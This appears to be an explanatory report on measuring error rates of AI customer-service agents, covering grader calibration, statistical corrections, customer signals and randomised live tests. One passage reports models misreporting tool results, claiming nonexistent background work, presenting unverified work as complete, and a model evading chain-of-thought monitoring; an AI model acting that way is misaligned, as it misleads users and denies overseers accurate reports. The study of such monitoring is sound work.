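| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model avoids errors by saying less. gpt-5-thinking and o3 made similar numbers of correct claims, so this hardly affects their comparison. But gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, so part of its improvement per response may come from shorter answers.

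To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right about errors that people had missed, which they took as a reason to trust it. That is some reassurance, but disagreement on one claim in four is large compared with an error rate of one claim in 22. The check also covered only claims the grader had extracted, so it could not find errors in claims the grader had overlooked. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, since the grader's mistakes should affect both models in similar ways. The gap between 22.0% and 4.8% is too wide to come from grading noise alone.

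OpenAI repeated the measurement for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and reported in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing, had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current news. The news site Aigazine gives overall error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. For GPT-5 Thinking it gives 1.1% and 7.3%, whereas the August figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine's numbers are right, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim fell by three quarters between the two measurements, while its rate per response rose by half. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way the grader splits responses into claims would explain this much better than a change in the model. Figures from different system cards are therefore unreliable for tracking progress over time.

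OpenAI has also measured how often its models mislead users about their own work, for example by misreporting what a tool returned or claiming to work in the background when nothing is running. These errors resemble announcing a refund that the agent never made. OpenAI used a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In conversations representative of ordinary use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, it caught 84% of the deceptive ones (its sensitivity), and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive.

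For GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran such monitors on large samples of real traffic from trials before the full release. The monitors flagged 1.6% of the traffic for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. These rates come closer to a live error rate than the factuality figures do, because the monitors checked what the models did in real use. But the error categories range from trivial to serious, so the total does not measure how much harm the errors did.

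### Conversations that users flagged

In its cards from July to October 2026, OpenAI measures factual errors on a different kind of sample. For GPT-5.6, it collected de-identified conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It then had the new models respond, and counted the responses that contained any error and those that repeated the flagged error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI says these conversations are especially prone to errors and do not represent its traffic.

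OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users flagged. OpenAI warns against reading the error rates on this sample as production rates, which it expects to be much lower. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again tests factual accuracy on user-flagged cases.

Flagged conversations make a good test of whether a developer has fixed known errors. They are easy to collect, and a few hundred of them contain more errors than thousands of random ones. But they can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each answer 5% of questions wrongly, and their errors are independent. If the test consists of questions that the old model got wrong, and it repeats its mistakes, the old model fails every question and the new model fails about 5%. The new model looks twenty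 times better, although the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI's comparison is unlikely to be that skewed, since the conversations may come from users of several models, but it probably favours the newer model somewhat.

The same caution applies to percentage improvements. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of companies' claims, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on user-flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on demanding prompts about medicine, law and finance. An operator can't work out from either figure how often the model would misinform customers, because neither includes the starting error rate on ordinary questions.

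Users can flag only the errors they notice. If the shop's agent tells a customer that the refund period is 14 days instead of 30, and the customer believes it, they will give up on the refund and report nothing.

Anthropic tested the factual accuracy of Claude Mythos Preview on fixed questions rather than customer conversations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card. The model answered 60.1% of one deliberately hard set correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. Such a test allows fair comparisons between models, but the result depends on how hard the questions are, and an operator can't infer a live error rate from it.

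### Errors that inspection misses

A log may show no error even though the customer was badly served. In the kettle case, the refund tool might report success, but the bank might reject the payment two days later. The order record might also contain the wrong delivery date. The agent would then apply the 30-day rule correctly to the wrong date, and the grader, which sees the same record, would agree. If the operator gives both the agent and the grader an outdated help page that lists the refund period as 14 days, the grader will mark the agent as correct when it tells a customer 14 days.

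Keeta's procedure probably undercounts errors of this kind. A conversation can't enter the high-score group if the verdict depends too heavily on evidence missing from the log, and if it enters through another group, it will probably be judged inconclusive. The procedure also requires a single faulty turn, which may exclude errors that build up over a conversation. These rules make the confirmed errors more trustworthy, but they also make the count lower and less representative.

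The log can also stop too early. In the Saudi conversation that the reviewer cleared, it ends before the customer confirms any order. The screen showed a suggested order from the wrong merchant, as in the conversation that went wrong, and the inspection could not establish whether this customer got the refund. The verdict "expected" means that the agent followed its policy up to where the log ends.

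Some errors are visible only in the model's reasoning, and newer models may reveal less there. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when researchers instructed it to. Those tests were deliberately adversarial, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. So if a monitor that relies on reasoning flags fewer responses from a new model, the model may be more honest or may only be revealing less in its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can also miss errors in the answer. OpenAI found cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol planned in its reasoning to disclose that a tool was broken, then presented unverified work as complete in its answer.

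The grader can see other statements but can't check them. With web access, it can look up a tax rate but not whether a courier rang the doorbell on Tuesday, and the shop's records may not settle that either. For its tests on public question sets, OpenAI had o3 list the claims in a response and check them in batches of ten with a web browser, marking each one true, false or unsure. How the operator counts the unsure claims can affect the error rate more than the number of claims marked false. If a grader marks 40 of 1,000 claims false and 100 unsure, the error rate is 4.0% when the operator counts the unsure claims as correct, 4.4% when it leaves them out, and 14% when it counts them as wrong.

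Inspection may also miss a larger share of errors for some groups of customers than for others. If Keeta's graders understood Portuguese better than Arabic, they would confirm a larger share of the agent's errors in Brazil than in Saudi Arabia. The agent could then have a lower confirmed-bad rate in Arabic even if it served Arabic speakers worse.

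## Correcting an error rate for the grader's own mistakes

A model grader passes some wrong conversations and flags some correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct conversations that it passes. An operator that knows both figures can calculate the true error rate from the share of conversations flagged. The operator has to compare the grader's judgments with people's to learn these figures.

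### Checking a grader against people

Experts in the operator's policy label a sample of conversations as right or wrong without seeing the grader's verdicts. Often several experts label each conversation and the majority decides. The operator uses some of these labels to improve the grader's instructions and holds out the rest as a test set. If someone reads the test conversations and then adjusts the instructions to fit them, the grader will do better on the test than on new conversations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) counts even informal adjustments of this kind as cheating.

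The simplest measure is how often the grader and the experts agree, but it misleads when errors are rare. Suppose that 200 of the online shop's 10,000 conversations (2%) are wrong, and that its grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conversations | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct conversations | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
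| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 9,470 conversations, or 94.7%. A useless grader that passed everything would agree with them on 98%.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned their labels at random, each in its usual proportions. Here pₑ is 0.02 × 0.065 + 0.98 × 0.935 = 0.918, so kappa is 0.36. The useless grader gets 0. But kappa also depends on how common errors are. If half of the conversations were wrong, the same grader would have a kappa of 0.75, so a kappa from a balanced test set can't be carried over to live traffic.

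Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't depend on how common errors are. This balanced accuracy is 87.5% for the shop's grader and 50% for the useless one. Collot and colleagues compare two graders on 1,000 cases, of which 8.3% were violations. Grader A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable cases, while grader B caught 57% and passed 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

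Collot and colleagues prefer A because it preserves more of the true difference between two agents' error rates. Grading multiplies that difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. However, A's many false flags make its counts noisier, and at an error rate of 2%, the extra noise would slightly outweigh A's advantage.

### Nubank's graders

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, built graders for an agent that handles questions about undelivered bank cards. Three operations analysts labelled conversations as pass or fail on each of five criteria and gave written reasons, and the team used the majority label. The team developed the grader's instructions on 70% of the labelled conversations and kept 30% for the final test.

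GPT-4.1-mini did the grading, at first with short hand-written instructions. GPT-5.1 then studied its mistakes together with the analysts' explanations and rewrote the instructions, over about 500 rounds. The table compares the accuracy of both versions with that of always guessing the more common label:

| Criterion | Labelled conversations | Always guessing | Hand-written | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
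| Card reissue failure | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Customer input verification | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Card delivery data check | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Completeness of the resolution | 90 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The grader did worse than guessing when it used the hand-written instructions for input verification. These were about 12 lines long and required it to check whether the agent had collected a full delivery address. The grader applied this check even when nobody needed a new card, and it failed the agent when a customer had only confirmed the address on file. Under the rewritten instructions, which are about 80 lines long, the grader first checks whether the bank is sending a replacement card and whether the address is new.

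The final test for this criterion had only about 27 conversations, so 88.9% means 24 correct verdicts, three more than guessing would give. The narrow margins that Gupta and colleagues report cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same conversations. The 15-point gain on the delivery data check is much more reliable because it rests on about 245 conversations. Still, a grader that is wrong in 27% of cases is a poor basis for an error rate, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether it mostly misses errors or mostly raises false flags. Nubank used its graders to screen out weak versions of the agent before live experiments, which requires less accuracy than measuring an error rate.

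The team also compared the verdicts of seven models on card reissue failures. With the hand-written instructions, most pairs barely agreed. GPT-4.1-mini gave every conversation the same label, so its kappa with GPT-4.1 was zero. A single label would score about 50%, but the table gives GPT-4.1-mini an accuracy of 77.8%, so the two results probably come from different set-ups. With the rewritten instructions, kappa rose to 0.745 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, and to 0.950 for GPT-5 and o3.

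High agreement between models suggests that they interpret the instructions in the same way, but they can still make the same mistakes. On a balanced set, a kappa of 0.95 means that two graders agree on about 97.5% of cases. If GPT-5 and o3 each matched the analysts 82% of the time, as GPT-4.1-mini did, they would give the same wrong label in about 17% of cases. All seven models come from OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't support the paper's claim that verdicts are stable across vendors. The paper doesn't report agreement among the three analysts, which would have been more informative because no grader can reliably match a majority label that is nearly random.

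### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Let r be the true error rate. The grader flags most of the real errors and a few of the correct conversations, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

Collecting the terms in r gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

r = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

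Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. In the shop's case, the grader flags 0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5% of conversations, more than three times the true rate. About three flags in four (490 of every 650) are false. The correction gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 2%, which is the true rate.

This grader overstates the error rate when the true rate is below 20% and understates it when the true rate is above 20%. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. OpenAI reported that 81% of its deception monitor's flags were correct on a labelled set, so that share would be lower on traffic with less deception.

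When errors are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to small errors in the grader's estimated specificity. If the specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the same measured rate of 6.5% would imply a true rate of 0.7%, while a specificity of 96% would imply 3.3%. An error of one point in the sensitivity would barely change the result. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, experts would have to label about 1,800 correct conversations.

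Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. If the grader has processed n conversations, and experts have labelled m₀ correct and m₁ wrong ones to measure its specificity (Sp) and sensitivity (Se), the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²,

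where f is the flagged rate. Grading more conversations shrinks only the first term. When errors are rare, the second term dominates, so most of the expert labels should go to correct conversations. The allocation rule that Lee and colleagues propose gives about seven correct conversations for every wrong one in the shop's case.

An operator could instead skip the grader and estimate the error rate directly from the expert labels. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate the grader must be for its corrected estimate to be more precise than this direct one. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when half of the conversations are wrong, which is the most favourable case, and above about 98% when 2% are wrong.

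They also tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Users' preferences are hard to predict. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched them in 68% of comparisons. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

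### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine labels with a few human ones without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a random sample of n conversations, and the grader labels both these and N others. The estimate is

r = flagged rate among the N − (flagged rate among the n − experts' error rate among the n).

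The part in brackets measures how far the grader overstates the error rate. Suppose experts label 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 conversations and find 20 errors, while the grader flags 65 of the same 1,000. It overstates the rate by 4.5 points. If it flags 6.5% of the other 9,000, the estimate is 6.5% − 4.5% = 2%. The 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(s²_d ÷ n + s²_g ÷ N),

where s²_d is the variance of the difference between the grader's label and the experts' label (each 1 for an error and 0 otherwise), and s²_g is the variance of the grader's labels.

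A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ that controls how much the grader counts:

r = experts' error rate among the n + λ × (flagged rate among the N − flagged rate among the n).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the original method is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction. They also derived the best value of λ, about 0.22 in the shop's case. Their formulas give these margins for the example:

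| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 6.5% | ±0.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 2% | ±2.0 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 2% | ±1.5 |
| 1,000 expert labels alone | 2% | ±0.9 |
| PPI++ | 2% | ±0.8 |

The uncorrected grader has the narrowest margin and the wrong answer. Two of the three corrections are less precise than the expert labels alone, and PPI++ is only slightly better. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of expert labels that such a combination is worth:

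effective labels = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ total conversations)),

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the experts'. For the shop's grader ρ² is 0.18, so its 1,000 expert labels are worth about 1,200. Arawjo advises aiming for at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to justify its use.

A better grader helps much more, especially one that raises fewer false flags. Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100% would make the 1,000 labels worth about 1,330, while raising the specificity from 95% to 99.5% would make them worth about 2,200. An operator whose agent rarely errs should therefore reduce false flags first.

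All these estimates need experts to label a random sample of cases, so the cases that an inspection like Keeta's picked out as suspicious can't serve as that sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes a fixed sampling scheme, although some newer methods let the choice of cases depend on earlier results.

### Biased graders and changing traffic

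Graders have known biases towards longer answers, towards answers in a particular position when they compare two, and towards answers from their own model. The length bias is the hardest to remove. An operator can reduce the position bias by showing the grader each pair in both orders, and the bias towards the grader's own model by using a grader from another developer, as Keeta does.

Arawjo illustrates the length problem with synthetic data. A developer instructs an interview-practice tool to write more plainly, which improves its feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it. The grader favors longer feedback, so its scores show no improvement (−0.08 points). Its scores agree closely with human ones, so an ordinary check would not expose the bias. Prediction-powered inference with 15 human labels per version estimates the improvement at 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to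 2.32.

Averaging several graders' scores doesn't remove a bias they share. Arawjo had six models from six providers score 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the averaged model scores did (p = 0.0002). This happened even though the averaged scores and the human ratings had a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.66, commonly called "substantial agreement". After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

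The grader's mistakes can also make an agent look biased against some customers when it isn't. Suppose the shop's agent errs in 2% of conversations with both native and non-native speakers, but the grader's specificity is 95% for native speakers and 90% for non-native speakers. The grader would flag 6.5% of conversations with native speakers and 11.4% of those with non-native speakers. The shop needs expert labels from each group to distinguish grader error from real unequal treatment.

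A grader's sensitivity and specificity can also change when the operator replaces the agent's model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a study from the job site Indeed, Fiedler (2026) had graders assess two models' answers to exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology. The grader Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity figures widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

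Lee and colleagues defend reusing the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity when only the error rate changes. Suppose the shop's error rate rises from 2% to 5% and the grader behaves as before. It now flags 8.75% of conversations, and the sensitivity and specificity correction gives exactly 5%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract the old 4.5 points and give 4.25%. But if the error rate stays at 2% and new kinds of request lower the grader's specificity to 93%, the first method gives 4.6% and the second 4.0%, so the shop would think its agent's error rate had roughly doubled. Fresh random labels protect against both kinds of change, so collecting them helps more than refining the formula.

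A reader can judge a corrected rate only if the operator publishes what went into it. Fiedler asks for the grader's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, the number of human labels, and whether the labelled outputs came from the model being assessed. Arawjo adds the grader's exact version and instructions, how the operator chose conversations to label, and how closely the human raters agreed.

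### How many conversations rare errors require

If reviewers check n random conversations and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. At an error rate of r, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals 5% when r ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes how researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, including within subgroups. If the shop finds no errors in 1,000 conversations, its error rate could be as high as about 0.3%. If only 100 of those conversations were with non-native speakers, the rate for that group could be as high as about 3%.

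The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 80%, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × n), or 0.375% for 1,000 conversations.

Estimating a rare error rate takes far more conversations than merely seeing one error:

| True error rate | Random conversations for a 95% chance of at least one error | Random conversations to estimate the rate to within a quarter of its value |
|---|---|---|
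| 2% | 150 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 61,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 615,000 |

The sample sizes that general advice recommends can therefore be far too small for this purpose. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which may be enough for scores that vary from case to case. At a 2% error rate, more than half of all random samples of 30 conversations would contain no errors.

An operator can estimate the error rate more precisely with the same number of expert labels by sampling flagged and passed conversations separately. Suppose the shop's experts label 500 of the 650 flagged conversations and 500 of the 9,350 passed ones, chosen at random within each group. Weighting the two groups' error rates by group size gives an overall rate with a margin of about ±0.6 percentage points, compared with ±0.9 for 1,000 labels chosen at random from all 10,000 conversations. The ±0.6 is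 approximate because the experts would find only about two errors among the passed conversations they label.

For still rarer failures, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests ways of estimating rates down to a few in 100,000 from 1,024 labelled outputs. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures for most of the paper's targets. Some of the methods use importance sampling, which draws more often from cases where failures are likely and then reweights the results. Most estimates were close to the true counts. But where the sampling covered the failures poorly, some were far too low, and others were far too high because a single rare failure dominated the result.

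## Customer signals and randomised comparisons on live traffic

Expert labels are expensive, but an operator can cheaply record how customers rate a conversation with its agent and whether they later return with the same problem, ask for a person, complain or appeal. These signals show whether customers accepted the outcome, not whether it was correct.

Customer signals can all favour the wrong decision. Suppose the kettle had arrived 60 days ago, too late for a refund under the shop's policy. If the agent grants one anyway, the customer will probably rate the agent highly and never write again. If the agent refuses, the customer may give a low rating, ask for a person and write again the next day.

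### What each signal reveals and misses

| Signal | Definition | Errors it reveals | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score | Customers' ratings in a survey after the conversation | Confusing or obviously wrong answers | Confident wrong answers that customers believe, and undeserved refunds |
| Self-service rate | Share of requests closed without a human employee | Needless handovers | Every error in a closed conversation, including those that made the customer give up |
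| Repeat contacts | Share of conversations after which the customer returns within a set period | Refunds announced but never issued | Errors that customers discover later or never |
| Requests for a person | Share of conversations in which the customer asks for an employee | Misunderstandings and repetitive replies | Errors that customers don't notice |
| Complaints | Formal objections to the service | Costly errors that customers can document | Errors too small to be worth the effort |
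| Reversed decisions | Share of the agent's decisions that staff later overturn | Wrong refusals that customers contest | Wrong refusals that nobody contests, and most undeserved approvals |

The signals also raise false alarms. Some customers ask for a person before they have explained their problem, and many return even when a person handled their chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 680,676 customer-service chats, most of them handled by people, at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao. In 43% of cases, the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. A repeat-contact rate is therefore hard to interpret without another rate to compare it with.

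Satisfaction scores also leave out most customers, who don't answer the survey. Only 17% of the Taobao chats received a rating. If annoyed customers are more or less likely to answer than contented ones, the average rating misrepresents the customers who didn't answer.

### Resolution rates

Vendors of customer-service agents often advertise a "resolution rate", which is hard to interpret unless they explain what they count as resolved. It may be only a self-service rate, in which case a customer who gave up counts as a success.

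Results from the company T-Tech show how much an agent's measured success rate depends on the definition of success. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new agent that answers questions about T-Tech's referral programme, which pays bonuses for inviting friends. The agent closed 80.8% of conversations without an employee, but customers made contact again within 48 hours in 28.9% of cases and within five days in 39.8%. If these rates cover the same conversations, between 52% and 71% ended without an employee and without a return within 48 hours, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Over five days, the range is 41% to 60%. Some customers may have returned with a new question, so the share of problems the agent solved remains uncertain.

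A vendor can also report a higher resolution rate by choosing which conversations to count. At Taobao, fewer than 10% of chats were standard enough for the agent to attempt. An agent that resolved 80% of those would resolve less than 8% of all chats. To interpret a resolution rate, readers therefore need to know what counts as resolved, how long the vendor waited for a repeat contact, and which conversations it left out.

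### How a randomised comparison works

An operator can test whether a new version of an agent is better by randomly assigning customers to the old or new version and comparing the results. It should randomise by customer rather than by conversation. Otherwise, a customer who got a wrong answer from the old version might return, be assigned to the new one, and give it a low rating because of the earlier mistake.

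Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance differences, so the difference in their results estimates the effect of the change. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which both groups go through the same seasons and marketing campaigns, and the same employees take over their difficult cases. The researchers also checked that the groups had similar traffic and handover rates before the test. Sharing employees keeps the comparison fair, but if the new agent frees up staff time, customers in both groups may get better help, which can hide that benefit.

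A before-and-after comparison lacks the protection of random assignment. In T-Tech's randomised test, the new agent's average rating was 4.38, and experts found errors in 9.3% of the interactions they reviewed. In the weeks after the full launch, the rating was about 4.1 and the error rate was 12.1%. The agent may have become worse, or customers may have brought different problems, so Stoianov and colleagues rightly treat the later figures as descriptive.

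A randomised comparison estimates the effect of the whole change. T-Tech changed the model, its tools and its documents together, so its comparison can't separate their effects. Randomisation balances the customers assigned to each version, but not those who answer the survey. At T-Tech, 8.8% of the new agent's customers responded, compared with 10.1% of the old system's, so the two groups of respondents may differ.

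Operators usually release a new version to a small share of traffic first, to limit the damage if it is bad. Nubank starts at 1% and then raises the share. Keeta requires a new model to match the current one in offline tests, perform acceptably in a live comparison and get a person's approval. At the rental platform Airbnb, one development version passed its checks for correctness and for support in the documents but failed an internal risk check, so the company held back the wider release.

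### How many conversations a comparison needs

A small first stage can reveal a disaster but not a modest improvement. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. To detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, the shop needs 7.84 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 graded conversations per group. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, it needs about 2,300.

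These figures assume perfect grading. With the shop's grader, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, a fall from 2% to 1.5% lowers the flagged rate only from 6.5% to 6.1%. The shop would then need about 66,000 conversations per group, even if the grader treats both versions alike. It would need even more if the same customers write repeatedly, because their conversations are not independent.

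At 1% of traffic, the shop's new version would handle 1,000 conversations a month. If experts graded these and 1,000 from the old version, they would have about a 75% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, but only a 13% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%.

Airbnb's results show how imprecise an early estimate can be. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Airbnb's old single-model agent with a new one in which one model makes the decisions and another writes the replies. At 5% of traffic, with about 1,300 customers in each group, the self-service rate was 5.1 percentage points higher with the new agent, with an interval from −2 to +12. Over the full experiment, with about 139,000 sessions per group, the gain was about 1.8 points. The early interval included this value, but the early estimate was nearly three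 times as large.

The same test shows why operators should count actual handovers rather than what the agent writes. Replies offering to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5% of all replies, and replies granting a customer's request for a person fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. But the share of cases that reached an employee barely changed (8.6% and 8.2%).

### Nubank's live tests

Nubank has published randomised results for five agents. It measures satisfaction with a transactional net promoter score, which is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the service (promoters) minus the percentage who would not (detractors). The score runs from −100 to +100, and a detractor who becomes a promoter counts twice. A gain of 37 points therefore doesn't mean that 37% more customers were satisfied. Gupta and colleagues report these changes, in percentage points:

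| Agent | Satisfaction | Self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

Satisfaction rose in all five tests. Self-service fell in only one, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to temporary failures of requests to the language model. The size of the gains depends heavily on what each agent replaced. The first card-delivery agent could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff. Later versions could also track a delivery and send a replacement card, so the improvement may come largely from new abilities rather than fewer mistakes.

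Gupta and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these results. *Screen Before You Serve*, Nubank's follow-up paper (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), gives both for the card-management agent, which replaced the card-delivery agent. Satisfaction rose by 36.7 points (95% interval 32.8 to 40.6) and self-service by 4.9 points (4.1 to 5.7), gains far too large to be due to chance.

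Nubank later replaced the card-management agent's model, GPT-5.2, with Qwen3.5-122B, a model with public weights. Self-service rose by another 8.8 points, while satisfaction changed by −1.2 points (interval −4.0 to +1.6). In the first simulated tests, the new model had failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, against 2.4% for GPT-5.2. Alcobaça and colleagues then revised its instructions, which reduced these failures. The live comparison measured satisfaction, self-service and speed but not errors, so it can't show whether the new model was as accurate as the old one.

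### The trade-off between satisfaction and self-service

Gupta and colleagues note that an operator can usually raise satisfaction by accepting a lower self-service rate. The operator can send hard cases and frustrated customers straight to staff and leave the easy cases to the agent.

Suppose 80% of the shop's customers have easy requests and 20% have hard ones. The agent's satisfaction score is +70 on easy requests and −20 on hard ones. If it handles everything, its self-service rate is 100% and its score is 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 20 = +52. If it hands over all the hard requests, its self-service rate falls to 80% and its score rises to +70, although none of its answers has improved.

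To avoid this distortion, the shop can average over all 1,000 customers, whether the agent or staff dealt with them. If staff score +10 on the hard requests, the overall score is +58. The handovers helped customers, but by 6 points rather than 18.

Nubank's card-delivery agent gained a feature of this kind, which detects frustration and passes the customer to staff. The feature can't explain most of the agent's improvement, because self-service rose by 29 points at the same time. But it complicates the comparison with expert staff, because Nubank scores the agent and its staff separately, and the staff receive the cases that the agent hands over. If those cases are harder and the customers angrier, the true gap between the agent and the experts is wider than the gap in the table.

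### Do offline scores predict live results?

Gupta and colleagues argue that their offline tests predict how customers will react. They compared ten card-delivery versions with the original. The two best versions had offline failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the original and satisfaction about 37 points higher. Another version barely improved on either measure.

This is encouraging, but ten versions is a small sample, and they were not independent. Nubank kept adding tools and instructions, which could have separately reduced offline failures and pleased customers. The graders had also screened out weak versions before the live tests, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of the rejected ones. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of correctness, and one of the offline criteria was conciseness, which customers may like even in a wrong answer.

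The follow-up tested whether simulated customers produce the same failure rates as real ones. Across four versions, the two rates had a correlation of 0.74. With only four points, two unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The same grader scored both sets of conversations, so the comparison tests the simulated customers rather than the grader.

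Meta ran a much larger test on a general assistant. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours and applied it to each version's answers to 4,832 fixed prompts. They then converted the score differences into predicted effects on engagement. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the unconverted score gave the wrong direction of effect 31 times, while the converted prediction never did.

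Li and colleagues made their predictions before the experiments but chose the analysis afterwards. Their result suggests that offline scores can be useful once an operator has calibrated them against live tests. However, it concerns engagement rather than errors. Meta counts a user's quick return as a success, but a shop's customer may come back quickly because they are still waiting for a refund.

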